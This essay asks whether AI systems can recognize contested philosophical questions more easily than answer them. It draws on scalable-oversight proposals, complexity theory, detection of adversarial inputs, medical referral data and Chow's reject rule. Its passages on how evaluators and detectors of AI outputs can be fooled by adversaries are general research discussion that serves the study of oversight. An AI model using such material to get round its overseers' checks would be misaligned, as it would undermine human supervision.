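In AI safety, the idea that checking is easier than finding supports a plan for supervising systems on work that people can't do themselves. Developers train language models partly on human judgments of their answers, but this stops working once people can't tell good answers from bad. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed that AI assistants should help with the judging. If a model writes a large program, a person may struggle to find its bugs. But if a second model points to a faulty line and an input that triggers the fault, the person can confirm the bug fairly easily.

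Leike calls it a very general principle that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Besides NP, the examples include sports, where spectators can see who is winning without being able to play well, and smartphones, which buyers can compare without being able to build one. Leike accepts some exceptions, such as encryption, which is easier to do than to break. Leike had already extended the principle to alignment research in the 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*.

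The experiment Leike presented supports a narrower claim. People who saw critiques written by a model found more flaws in summaries than people who didn't, but a reader can compare a summary with the original text. Philosophy is more like economic policy, and Leike did not know whether society has a good way to tell which policies are good. Leike has since said, in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. If so, they haven't yet tested the principle on superhuman models, where the plan most depends on it.

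The AI researcher Jason Wei turned the same idea into a rule about training. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A task suits training best when five conditions hold:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
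- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- Solutions to the same problem are easy to rank.

Wei also gives examples in which checking an answer is no easier than finding one. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and someone can propose a new diet in a moment, but testing it would take years.

An answer to the health agency's question fails the first of Wei's conditions, because informed people disagree about which answer is good. Flags on decisions fit the conditions better. Wei points out that preparing an answer key in advance makes checking easier. Philosophers could write a set of decisions and note in a key which ones depend on a known dispute, and anyone could then check a system's flags against the key in seconds. Leike describes testing evaluators in a similar way, by inserting a flaw into a real answer and seeing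 whether they find it. If Wei's law holds, developers should find it easier to train systems to recognize contested questions than to answer them, at least for disputes the philosophers had thought of.

### Wentworth's objection and the replies

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that the intuition behind the principle comes from a biased sample. People who think about P versus NP work on problems in NP, which by definition have solutions that are easy to check. Their experience therefore supports only the much weaker claim that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy.

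Wentworth's counterexample uses computer programs to show that verifying an answer can be harder than generating one. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, such as one that prints a single word and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it halts.

Several commenters replied that this compares two different tasks. The writer can choose one easy program, while the checker has to be ready for any program. A program that prints one word is as easy to check as to write. In NP, the checker also receives a proof along with the answer, so a fair version would require the writer to prove that the program halts. One commenter suggested a different example, in which the writer multiplies two large primes and hands over the product. Nobody knows a quick way to confirm that such a number has exactly two prime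 factors without finding them. Here too, checking becomes easy if the writer hands over the primes.

Another commenter thought people get the intuition from everyday life. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. A checker can also refuse borderline cases. A customer who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is barely over can ask for a taller pile.

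Wentworth answered that reviewing is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. Checking gets much harder when someone may be trying to fool the checker. For example, it is easier to write secure software than to verify that someone else's is secure. The commenter agreed about arbitrary software, but said that once someone finds a security hole, other people can usually confirm it fairly easily. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice the exceptions. The commenter suggested looking for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and reported that in a contest for deceptive code, lay people could see the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

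This defence works for confirming that a particular fault exists. Another commenter pointed out that confirming there are no faults is much harder, because the checker has to rule out every possible one. 3-SAT has the same imbalance. A guest list that satisfies the host's rules proves that they are compatible, but nobody knows of a kind of short proof that would work for every incompatible set of rules.

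### Whether checking is easier in philosophy

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a July 2026 guest essay for the research organization Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that people can generally judge philosophy that is better than their own. For example, it is easier to know that Derek Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level. The essay's proposed "escalating ladder" relies on this ability. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on how well the systems reason, whether or not the graders agree with the conclusions, and developers would use the grades to make systems somewhat better than the graders. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on.

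However, judging that a piece of philosophy is good is different from verifying its conclusions. A reader can admire Parfit's reasoning and still reject the view it supports. Bentham's Bulldog considers a version of this problem in which the ideal Kantian is neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian, so the ladder could lead to several incompatible views.

The essay's reply is that philosophers already know some things that they can't check directly. They know, for example, that logical positivism was wrong to hold that a statement about the world is meaningless unless observation could test it. Whatever allowed them to learn this may also work for harder questions. Still, Bentham's Bulldog gives only about 60% odds that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

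Thornley, by contrast, thinks that checking philosophy is hardly quicker than producing it, and that philosophers make enough errors that their successors can't rely on earlier work. Arguments may also fail where basic intuitions clash. Thornley's example is Bernard Williams, who lacked the concept of a normative reason on which Parfit's view depended, and Parfit could do nothing to change that.

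Dai adds that the tree of arguments, counterarguments and replies grows exponentially, and that nobody knows how much of it people must explore to solve a given problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a view faces three serious objections, each objection has three possible replies, and each reply meets three new objections. Five rounds of objection and reply then produce 9⁵ = 59,049 lines of argument.

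A complete defence of the view needs only one good reply to each objection, which leaves 3⁵ = 243 lines. Checking it would take much less reading than searching the whole tree for one, so this counts in favour of Bentham's Bulldog. But the defence still triples in length with every round, whereas a proposed solution to 3-SAT has only one entry per variable. The checker also has to decide whether each reply succeeds, and Dai observes that philosophers who have read the same arguments can reach very different conclusions.

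Mathematicians can use a machine to do much of this checking. In October 2026 OpenAI released proofs of hundreds of open problems, some of which had been certified by Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*, a page of blog posts, that at first humans appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz then spent weeks working through one of them. Philosophers have no equivalent of Lean for the premises they dispute, so they have to check an argument by understanding it, which is slow.

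Checking a philosophical answer is easiest when it exposes an error. A reader who sees a fatal objection to one variant of a view can reject that variant without examining the others. Accepting a view is slower, because the reader has to be convinced that no objection succeeds.

### Recognition starts without an answer or a question

Even if philosophical answers were easy to check, that would not make philosophical questions easy to recognize, because the person who has to recognize one starts with only a decision. Nobody at the health agency had asked whether extra years of life matter, let alone proposed an answer to check.

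The comparison with NP does help show what makes a flag useful. A good flag on the agency's decision would include the question, two views that informed people hold, and the treatment each view favours. A reader could check this in a minute without deciding which view is right. The flag is like the guest list, which is easy to check once someone has produced it. But recognizing the question means producing the flag, which corresponds to finding a solution, so the ease of checking solutions in NP gives no reason to think recognition is easy.

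A better reason for optimism is that the search may be short. A system with a list of 100 disputes could check, for each one, whether the rival views recommend different options. That takes 100 tests per decision, compared with the 2¹⁰⁰ assignments in a blind search for a 3-SAT solution with 100 variables. Some decisions depend on a combination of disputes, as the caterer's did. Checking every group of three would take 161,700 tests, which is still feasible for a computer if each test is quick.

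The list may also leave out the question that matters, as the PhilPapers survey leaves out advance directives. This can't happen in 3-SAT, because the formula contains all of its variables.

Overseers will find it much easier to correct false alarms than misses. The invented system described earlier flags about 500 decisions a day by mistake and misses one that depends on a contested question. If checking a flag takes one minute, an overseer can check every flag and remove the false alarms in about eight and a half hours. The missed decision is among nearly 9,500 that the system did not flag, and to find it the overseers would have to look for hidden commitments themselves. If they reviewed 500 of those decisions at random and overlooked nothing, they would have about a 5% chance of finding it.

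## Mathematical results on detecting a feature without solving the problem

Some results in computer science are a closer analogy to recognizing a philosophical question than checking solutions is. They concern how hard it is to detect that a problem has some feature, such as having a solution or depending on a particular input, compared with solving it. Detecting the feature is sometimes far easier, but sometimes almost as hard or even harder.

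### Knowing that a solution exists

One might expect it to be much easier to learn that a set of rules has a solution than to find one. For 3-SAT it isn't. Suppose a host has three friends, Ann, Bob and Cal, and four rules:

- A or B
- not A or B
- not A or C
- not B or not C

The host also has a machine that answers only whether a set of rules is compatible. It answers yes for these four. When the host adds a rule that Ann comes, it answers no, because Ann's presence would require both Bob and Cal, who can't come together. The original rules have a solution, but none that includes Ann, so she has to stay away. The host then rules Ann out and asks whether Bob can come, and the machine answers yes. It answers no when the host asks whether Cal can join Bob. The only acceptable guest list is Bob alone.

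The host could work out a list from the machine's four answers, although the machine never proposed one. With n variables, the host needs one question about the original rules and n more, so 101 questions are enough for 100 variables. If the machine takes T steps to answer each question, finding a solution takes about (n + 1)T steps. A quick way to detect that a solution exists would therefore also give a quick way to find one. Computer scientists call this self-reducibility, because the search is reduced to smaller cases of the same yes-or-no problem. A similar reduction exists for every NP-complete problem, according to lecture notes from the University of Toronto.

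For other problems, detection can be much easier than finding a solution. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a quick method for telling whether any whole number is prime. A number above 1 that isn't prime must be a product of smaller numbers, but the method doesn't reveal them, and nobody has published a quick way for an ordinary computer to factor every large number. The host's trick fails here because the method shows only whether a number is prime. To close in on a factor, someone would need to know, for example, whether the number has a factor between 2 and 1,000.

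The result for 3-SAT would count against the claim about philosophy if recognition meant telling whether a fully defensible view exists. Suppose an adviser could say, for any list of conditions, whether some fully defensible theory of population ethics meets them all. A questioner could then assemble the theory by adding conditions one at a time, as the host assembled the guest list, so the adviser would already be able to answer the question.

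But suppose an adviser can only recognize whether a decision depends on a philosophical dispute. If told to assume that years of life are what count, the adviser will say that the health agency's decision no longer depends on the dispute. The adviser will say the same if told to assume that lives are what count. The replies are the same whichever assumption is true, so no series of such questions would reveal which one is true.

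### Whether a decision depends on a question

Recognition involves telling whether a decision depends on something, and mathematicians have defined dependence precisely for functions whose inputs and outputs are each 0 or 1. The textbook *Boolean Function Complexity* (Jukna, 2012) defines such a function as depending on an input if, for at least one setting of the other inputs, changing that input changes the output.

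If the other inputs are fixed, checking whether an input matters takes two evaluations, one for each of its values. If the other inputs can vary, the problem is NP-complete. To see why, suppose a dinner takes place exactly when x AND φ(y) is true, where x means "the hall is free" and φ(y) means "guest list y meets every rule".

If a list breaks a rule, there is no dinner, even if the hall is free. If a list meets every rule, the dinner takes place exactly when the hall is free. The outcome therefore depends on x exactly when at least one acceptable list exists. The host could use a quick general method for detecting dependence to find out whether the rules are compatible, which would solve 3-SAT. The problem is also in NP, because a single setting of the other inputs at which x changes the outcome proves dependence. *Propositional Independence* (2011) shows that the opposite problem, deciding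 whether a formula is independent of a set of variables, is coNP-complete. This makes it as hard as showing that a 3-SAT formula has no solution.

With Ann, Bob and Cal there are eight possible guest lists, and the hall matters only when Bob is the only guest. Someone who tried the other seven lists would see no sign that the hall mattered.

A single decision is like the easy version because its facts are fixed. To tell whether the agency's choice depends on the dispute over years and lives, someone works out what each view recommends and compares the results. With k rival views, recognition takes at most k conditional answers. Answering the question also requires choosing among the views, which is usually most of the work when the question is contested.

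Recognition saves work only if that choice is hard to make. A system that already had a justified view would need only one conditional answer to act, but might need all k to recognize the question. If the conditional answers are hard to work out, for example because each one needs a long forecast of consequences, recognizing the question could take more work than applying a settled answer to it.

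The count of k also assumes that someone has written down the rival views. The agency's formula takes ages and costs as inputs, but it has no input for whether to count years or lives. Changing the ages and costs would never reveal that the results depend on this choice, because the formula would still count years. Someone has to write a second formula that counts lives, which requires having thought of the question.

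Other disputes can make even a single decision hard to examine. Suppose the decision also involves ten other questions with two sides each. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of positions on them, and the original question might affect the decision under only one. Testing both sides of the original question under every combination takes 2,048 conditional answers, and with 30 other questions it takes more than two billion.

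Checking a whole policy is like the hard version of the problem. Before releasing a system, a developer may want to know whether there is any possible case in which its decision would depend on a certain dispute. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe each case, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible cases, and no known method is quick for every policy. Some policies are easy to check. Anyone who reads that the agency ranks treatments by total years can construct a case in which counting lives would give a different result. But a large neural network has no such formula to read. Its developer might be able to build a system that recognizes contested questions as they come up, and still be unable to guarantee beforehand that none will.

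### Estimating dependence from a sample

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron (1998), in *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation*, studied how much one can learn from a sample of cases about whether a function has some property. With high probability, their tester must accept any function that has the property and reject any function that is far from having it, which means that the function differs from every function with the property on more than a share ε of cases. The tester may accept or reject a function that narrowly misses having the property.

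They compare testing with learning, in which an algorithm must produce a rule that predicts the function well. In proper learning, the rule must itself have the property being tested. For example, if someone wants to know whether a committee awards grants by some points system, a proper learner would take past decisions and find a points system that predicts them.

Goldreich and colleagues prove that testing is never much harder than proper learning. Suppose ε is 10%. The tester first runs the learner with an error limit of 5%, then compares the resulting points system with fresh decisions from the committee. It accepts if the two disagree on less than 7.5% of the sample. If the committee uses a points system, the learner's version will probably pass. If the committee's decisions are far from every points system, any points system the learner produces will be wrong on more than 10% of cases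 and will probably fail. The comparison adds little work because the number of fresh decisions it needs doesn't depend on how complicated the applications are.

Testing can also be far easier than learning. One example in Goldreich and colleagues amounts to testing whether an office approves everyone who ticks the first of 31 yes-or-no boxes on a form. An auditor can take a random sample of decisions and look for someone who ticked that box and was refused. If such refusals make up at least 1% of all decisions, a sample of 299 has at least a 95% chance of containing one (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹). But learning the office's whole policy could take on the order of a billion examples, because its decisions about everyone else may follow no pattern.

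For some random processes, testing is harder than learning. Suppose a source produces sequences of 100 coin tosses. A learner who may assume that the tosses are independent and come from one coin needs only to estimate how often it lands heads. A tester has to check that assumption. This includes ruling out, for example, a source that picks its sequences from a secret half of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible ones, which Goldreich and colleagues prove would take an exponentially large sample. The proof for points systems doesn't carry over, because comparing two random sources can take far more examples than comparing two rules.

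Someone who recognizes philosophical questions is in a similar position to the tester, because they can't assume that a decision contains one.

*Testing Juntas Nearly Optimally* (Blais, 2009) studies whether a function depends on at most k of its n inputs, a property that is closer to recognition. Computer scientists call such a function a k-junta. The tester can choose values for the inputs and ask for the function's output. It must distinguish, with high probability, k-juntas from functions that differ from every k-junta on at least a fraction ε of the possible input settings. Blais proved that the number of questions it needs grows no faster than k/ε + k log k, however large n is.

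The tester starts with two random cases. If their outputs differ, at least one of the inputs on which they differ must matter. The tester changes half of those inputs, checks whether the output changes, and keeps halving the set until it finds an input that matters. With 1,000 inputs, this takes about ten questions. The tester then holds that input fixed and tries new pairs of cases. It rejects the function if it finds more than k inputs that matter, and accepts it if it hasn't done so after 12(k + 1)/ε rounds.

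For k = 1 and ε = 10%, the tester runs at most 240 rounds of two questions each. Two searches among 1,000 inputs add about 20 questions, bringing the maximum to about 500. To stop the total from growing with n, Blais sorts the inputs at random into a fixed number of groups and searches for a group that matters. There are at least 10²⁰ groups, so for any realistic n, searching them is no faster than searching the inputs themselves.

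The method requires inputs that vary independently, but the facts of real cases often don't. For example, older patients usually have fewer years left. *Almost Optimal Testers for Concise Representations* (2019) gives a tester that doesn't have this requirement and needs about k/ε questions, ignoring logarithmic factors.

These results favour the claim that recognition is easier, because a tester can learn what a policy depends on without learning the policy. The agency could take a random sample of past cases and run both its own formula and a rival formula that counts lives. If the two formulas disagree on at least 1% of cases, a sample of 299 will probably include a disagreement, and checking it takes 598 conditional answers. The sample size needed does not depend on how many facts describe each case.

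However, a tester may ignore rare cases. If the host had 100 friends and only one acceptable guest list, the dinner would depend on the hall for one list in 2¹⁰⁰, and a tester could treat it as never depending on the hall. *Settling the query complexity of non-adaptive junta testing* (2017) proves that a tester that chooses all its questions in advance needs a number of questions at least proportional to 1/ε, even if it only has to tell a function that is always 0 from functions that are far from ignoring any of their inputs. If the agency's formulas disagreed on one case in a million, the agency would have to sample about three million cases for a 95% chance of finding a disagreement, and missing it could still lead to a patient's death.

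### Detecting a manipulated input

An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it so slightly that a person sees no difference. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Building classifiers that label these images correctly proved very hard, so many researchers tried to build systems that would at least detect and reject them. They hoped that detecting these images would be easier than classifying them correctly, just as recognizing a philosophical question might be easier than answering it.

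*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) treats a detector as a classifier that can also refuse to label an image. The detector has to label ordinary images correctly, and when an attacker changes one by up to ε, it has to give the correct label or refuse. Tramèr proved that any such detector can be turned into a classifier that never refuses and that labels an image correctly after any change of up to ε/2.

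A three-digit code works the same way. Suppose a sender writes 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". A detector that accepts only these two messages rejects any message with one or two wrong digits, because turning one into the other takes three changes. Suppose 010 arrives and the receiver knows that at most one digit is wrong. The detector rejects it, so the receiver tries every message that differs from it by one digit, which are 110, 000 and 011. The detector accepts only 000, so the answer is "no".

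The proof for images follows the same steps. The original image lies within ε/2 of the altered one, so a search of all images within that distance will find at least one that the detector accepts. Every image in the search is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of the original, where the detector never gives a wrong label, so the first accepted image the search finds will have the correct label.

The search is easy for three digits but infeasible for images, so the classifier would be far too slow to use. Tramèr's result leaves open whether detection takes much less computation than classification, but it shows that the two need the same amount of training data, apart from the factor of two in the size of the change. Tramèr argues that this is still informative, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does.

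Tramèr applied the result to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported performance implied a slow classifier far better than any that researchers had built. One detector reportedly handled 75% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. This implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes half as large, but the best known classifier reached only 30%. Stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors. Where performance was mathematically guaranteed, the figures fitted the theorem closely. The classifier Tramèr examined had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against changes of a certain size, and the detector had 37% against changes twice as large.

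Tramèr's detector resembles an AI system that decides ordinary cases itself and refers the contested ones. If the theorem applied to philosophy, a system that did this reliably could also answer many of the questions it referred, by finding a similar case that it would decide itself. But the theorem relies on the two cases having the same correct answer.

The health agency's choice shows how this can fail. If each of the five older patients gained 12 years instead of eight, both views would favour funding them. A system that copied that answer to the actual case would fund them there too. Someone who counts years would object that the missing four years per patient change the answer. Treating those years as a minor difference therefore builds a hidden commitment to counting lives into the system.

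### When there are many acceptable answers

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, extend the comparison to systems that generate text or other open-ended output. They compare detection, in which a defender flags inputs the model would get wrong, with mitigation, in which the defender must either flag the input or give a good answer, replacing the model's if necessary.

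For classification, either kind of defence can be converted into the other without an infeasible search. A detector becomes a mitigating defender by keeping its flags and returning the model's answer on unflagged inputs. A mitigating defender can serve as a detector by flagging every input on which its answer differs from the model's. This equivalence is weaker than Tramèr's because the mitigating defender may still refuse to answer, whereas Tramèr's classifier always gives a label.

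The disagreement test works because each input in a classification task has one correct label, so two different labels can't both be right. If a task has many acceptable answers, two good systems will usually give different ones, so the test would flag almost everything. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task in which mitigation is possible but detection is not, if certain cryptographic tools exist.

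The task has questions with levels of difficulty, and an acceptable answer to a question at level k is itself a question at level k + √k or higher. An attacker can feed a model its own answers until it reaches a question that is too hard for it. Encryption hides the level, so the defender can't tell that question from an ordinary one. But the defender can answer every question by doing some extra work on each. If training the model took K examples, the extra work takes on the order of √K examples, or about 100 for a model trained on 10,000. According to a related paper, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), detection is strictly harder than producing a good answer in tasks like this one.

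Recognition has an advantage here because it looks for disagreement between views rather than errors. If two informed advisers give different answers because they hold different moral views, a system should flag the difference even if neither has made a mistake. But two caterers with the same moral views will also write different menus, so a system that flagged every difference between them would flag nearly every menu. It would do better to compare two menus from the same caterer that differ only in how much weight the caterer gives to animals.

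### Which features make detection easy

The table sorts the features on which these results depend and shows whether contested philosophical questions seem to share them.

| Feature of the problem | Effect on detection | Philosophical questions |
|---|---|---|
| All other facts are fixed | Two evaluations show whether a yes-or-no input matters | True of a single decision if other disputes are held fixed, but not of a whole policy |
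| The feature appears in many cases | A few hundred random cases will probably reveal it | True of some everyday formulas, but not of rare cases with high stakes |
| The detector can handle modified versions of the problem | Detecting a solution leads to finding one | Assuming either view removes the dispute, so the replies don't reveal which is right |
| Each altered case is close to a clear case with the same answer | A detector can be turned into a slow solver | Often false, since a small difference may be what the dispute is about |
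| Only one answer is acceptable | Disagreement reveals an error | Disagreement may reveal a contested question without showing who is wrong |

These theorems are analogies and prove nothing about philosophy. They concern exactly defined functions, codes and random processes, whereas there is no agreed way to measure how far apart two moral cases are or to list every view someone might reasonably hold.

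## Generalists who refer cases to specialists

Family doctors refer patients whose illnesses they can't diagnose, and most people who consult a lawyer know little law. If noticing a problem took as much skill as solving it, neither arrangement would work. Both do work to some extent, which is evidence that a poor philosopher could still recognize a philosophical question. But generalists also often miss cases they should refer.

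### Melanoma in primary care

Melanoma is a dangerous skin cancer that can look like a harmless mole. A primary care doctor can try to diagnose a mole, or can decide only whether it needs a specialist or a biopsy, in which a laboratory examines the tissue. Deciding whether to refer is like recognizing a philosophical question, because the doctor doesn't have to settle what the mole is.

*A comparison of dermatologists' and primary care physicians' accuracy in diagnosing melanoma* (2001), a systematic review of 32 studies, reports results for diagnosis separately from results for deciding whether to biopsy or refer. For diagnosis, hit rates ranged from 81% to 100% for dermatologists and from 42% to 100% for primary care doctors. For biopsy or referral, they ranged from 82% to 100% for dermatologists and from 70% to 88% for primary care doctors. The lowest rate in primary care was much higher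 for biopsy or referral than for diagnosis, but the highest rate was lower. The reviewers concluded that the data were inadequate to show a difference between the two groups of doctors on either task.

The evidence on diagnosis has since become much clearer. *Skin Cancer Diagnosis by Lesion, Physician, and Examination Type* (Chen, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined 100 studies of skin cancer. The table gives its results for melanoma, with and without a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that shows structures below the skin's surface.

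| Doctors | By eye or from ordinary photographs | With a dermatoscope or its images |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced dermatologists | 76.9% hits, 10.9% false alarms | 85.7% hits, 18.7% false alarms |
| Inexperienced dermatologists | 78.3% hits, 33.8% false alarms | 78.0% hits, 30.5% false alarms |
| Primary care doctors | 37.5% hits, 15.4% false alarms | 49.5% hits, 8.7% false alarms |

Primary care doctors failed to identify more than half of the melanomas, yet the older studies found that these doctors would biopsy or refer at least 70%. This suggests that recognition is much easier than diagnosis, although the figures come from different studies and any doctor can catch more melanomas by referring more patients. The inexperienced dermatologists in the table caught as many melanomas by eye as the experienced ones, but had three times the rate of false alarms.

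It is fairer to compare how well doctors rank lesions, regardless of where they set the cut-off. Between 2001 and 2003, researchers asked 101 dermatologists and 115 primary care doctors to score 30 photographs for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma and whether it needed a biopsy or referral. They then calculated roughly how often a doctor would score a true case above a lesion that was not one. Guessing would give 0.5. For diagnosis, dermatologists reached 0.89 and primary care doctors 0.80. For biopsy or referral, the figures were 0.84 and 0.76, so the specialists' lead was almost as large.

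Generalists can therefore make up for weaker judgment by referring cases on less suspicion, but referral did not bring their judgment much closer to a specialist's. An AI system that is bad at philosophy might likewise catch most contested questions by flagging many questions.

Referral only helps if something about the case arouses suspicion. *Recognition of skin malignancy by general practitioners* reports a British trial in which doctors missed a third of the skin cancers, including both melanomas. The researchers thought the result would apply more widely, but noted that the trial was highly artificial and that the doctors might have referred all of these patients in ordinary practice.

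Better tools can help generalists refer the right cases. The randomized trial *Dermoscopy improves accuracy of primary care physicians to triage lesions* found that using a dermatoscope improved their referrals without adding unnecessary consultations. But Jones, Jurascheck and colleagues (2019), in *Dermoscopy for melanoma detection and triage in primary care*, note that doctors without training may do no better with it than with the naked eye.

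### Urgent cancer referrals in England

England has written rules for referral. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service, uses a 3% chance of cancer as its usual threshold for urgent referral, down from 5% before 2015. For example, NICE's *Update information* says that it now recommends referral for symptoms that indicate "a 3% or more probability" of oesophageal or stomach cancer.

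A general practitioner (GP) doesn't have to estimate that probability, because specialists and statisticians have already translated it into symptoms. NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015), last updated in April 2026, recommends urgent referral for anyone aged 40 or over who coughs up blood without an explanation. For a suspicious mole, the GP adds up points:

- Two points each for a change in size, an irregular shape and an irregular colour.
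- One point each for a diameter of at least 7 mm, inflammation, oozing and a change in sensation.

A score of three or more leads to a referral. A mole that has grown and now measures 8 mm scores three, so the GP should refer the patient even if it looks harmless. The GP needs to know very little about melanoma to apply this list.

Most of these referrals are false alarms. According to NHS England, 6.0% of urgent referrals led to a cancer diagnosis in the year to March 2023, the latest figure in the UK government's *Technical annex to the 2026 National Cancer Plan* (2026). GPs made 3.2 million urgent referrals in 2024–25. If the share was still 6%, about three million of those patients did not have cancer.

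Urgent referrals accounted for 55.6% of the cancers that doctors began to treat in the year to March 2023. This figure leaves out people who never receive treatment. By a broader measure, around 40% of people with cancer are diagnosed after an urgent GP referral (NHS England, 2024). The rest include people diagnosed through screening and people whose GPs referred them less urgently. About a fifth of cancers are found only as emergencies, so the 44.4% of treated cancers outside the urgent route are not all cases that a GP missed.

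The system has found more cancers by referring many more people. Between the year to March 2010 and the year to March 2023, urgent referrals rose from 1,730 to 5,071 per 100,000 people. The share that proved to be cancer fell from 10.8% to 6.0%, while the share of treated cancers found this way rose from 42.3% to 55.6%. Per 100,000 people, that is about 187 cancers in the first year and 304 in the last. The additional 3,341 referrals therefore found about 117 more cancers, a rate of 3.5%. Some of the increase reflects an ageing population, but this rough rate is close to the 3% threshold.

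Success also depends on the type of cancer. In the same year, urgent referrals found 67.4% of treated skin cancers but only 2.8% of those in the brain and central nervous system. This is partly because NICE advises GPs to consider ordering a brain scan directly for adults with certain symptoms. But a changing mole is also easier to see than a brain tumour, whose early symptoms may have many other causes. The health agency's formula is more like the tumour, because its results don't look unusual.

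GPs can use a "non-specific symptoms" route to refer patients with symptoms that several cancers share, such as unexplained weight loss, without naming the cancer they suspect. Of these referrals, 2.6% lead to a cancer diagnosis. An AI system that suspects a philosophical dispute but can't tell which one could similarly refer the case without naming the question. This would produce more false alarms and more work for whoever received the case.

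### When the pattern is unfamiliar

Referral works much less well for rare diseases. The European Union counts a disease as rare if it affects no more than one person in 2,000, and many are far rarer. If a disease affects one person in 50,000, a GP with 2,000 patients has about a 4% chance of having a patient with it. Most GPs would never see a case. But there are thousands of rare diseases, so a GP will probably have some patients who have one.

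Faye and colleagues (2024) analysed a survey of more than 6,500 people with rare diseases across Europe. Diagnosis took close to five years on average from the first symptoms, and 56% of respondents waited more than six months for a diagnosis after first seeing a health professional about their symptoms. Some of this delay has causes other than a failure of recognition, such as waits for appointments or tests, and diseases that specialists also struggle to identify.

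A GP can sometimes recognize that a case needs a specialist without recognizing the disease, for example when several treatments have failed or the symptoms don't fit any common illness. A system that applies a formula to a budget gets no such warning. If hundreds of philosophical disputes each come up rarely, a system may learn to recognize the famous ones and still miss much of the total.

### Problems that people don't call legal

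In law, the person with the problem has to notice it before a lawyer can help. In *Accessing Justice in the Contemporary USA*, the sociologist Rebecca Sandefur (2014) reports a survey of 668 adults in a Midwestern city. Interviewers asked about evictions, disputed bills, unpaid debts and other situations that the researchers had chosen because civil law applied to them. Two-thirds of the adults had experienced at least one in the previous 18 months.

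Interviewers then asked each person to describe one situation by choosing from a list that included "legal", "private" and "bad luck / part of life". People could choose as many descriptions as they liked. Although the situations had a legal side and "legal" was on the list, people chose it for only 9% of them. They described 56% as bad luck, part of life or part of God's plan.

The 9% figure probably makes them look more ignorant than they are, though. The interviewers asked which descriptions best fit the situation, and someone who calls an eviction bad luck may still know that landlords have to follow the law.

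People used or considered using a lawyer for 39% of the situations they described as legal, compared with 14% of the others. Cost played a part in only 17% of the cases in which people had not gone to anyone outside their own circle for advice.

But the same figures show that people can find the right specialist without this kind of recognition. Out of 100 situations, people described about nine as "legal" and used or considered a lawyer for three or four of those. They also used or considered a lawyer for about 13 of the other 91, so nearly four-fifths of the situations in which people thought of a lawyer were ones they had not described as legal. Some may have just known that people who divorce usually see a lawyer. A similar rule could help an AI system, which could refer every decision about an advance directive without working out which question it raised.

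Lawyers train to recognize legal questions, a skill American law schools call issue spotting. In a typical exam, students read a story and must find the legal issues, state the rule for each, apply it to the facts and reach a conclusion. Suppose a shop assistant locks a customer in a storeroom on suspicion of theft, and the customer cuts a hand climbing out of the window. Most readers would see that the assistant behaved badly, but a law student should also ask whether this was false imprisonment, whether the shop had a legal right to detain a suspected thief, and who is responsible for the cut.

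Students can do this because they have already learned what a court requires for each type of claim. This suggests that recognizing a question and answering it are partly the same skill, since students use the same rules to find the relevant facts and to settle the case. But where the law is unclear, examiners often give marks for arguing both sides, so a student can do well without knowing how a court would decide. That is close to recognizing a contested philosophical question, except that students in an exam already know to look for issues, and they know from the course title what kind to expect.

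### Chow's rule for when to refer

A system that can refer cases needs a rule for choosing which ones to refer. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the standard rule in papers published in 1957 and 1970, for machines that read printed characters and could reject those they could not classify with enough confidence.

Let e be the chance that the system's own answer is wrong, M the cost of a mistake and R the cost of a referral. If the system answers, the expected cost is eM. If it refers the case and the specialist always gets it right, the cost is R. The system should therefore refer when eM is greater than R, or when

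e > R/M.

Under Chow's rule, if a mistake is 20 times as bad as a referral, a generalist should refer a case whenever their chance of error is above 5%. If England's 3% threshold for cancer referrals followed this rule, it would imply that missing a cancer is about 33 times as bad as making a referral.

Specialists can also be wrong, with probability s. Referral then has an expected loss of R + sM, so the system should refer only when e is greater than R/M + s. If R and M stay the same and the specialist is wrong 2% of the time, the threshold rises from 5% to 7%. If philosophers were wrong about a contested question 30% of the time, the threshold would be 35%. A system at least as reliable as the philosophers would never refer the question to them.

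### Referral by confidence and referral by topic

Under Chow's rule, a system refers a case when its confidence is too low. It could instead refer every case on certain topics, however confident it is. Suppose a scheduling agent is 97% sure that people should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and its decision depends on whether they should. If the penalty is 5 for a referral and 100 for an error, Chow's rule lets the agent act on its own view, because its 3% chance of error is below the 5% threshold. The agent would still have to refer the case if a topic rule covered decision theory.

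Chow's rule is better if the 97% is accurate. If the people who receive the case are right only 60% of the time, referring it raises the chance of error from 3% to 40% and takes more time. Someone who still prefers the topic rule needs a reason other than accuracy, such as that people have a right to make certain decisions themselves, even if they make them badly.

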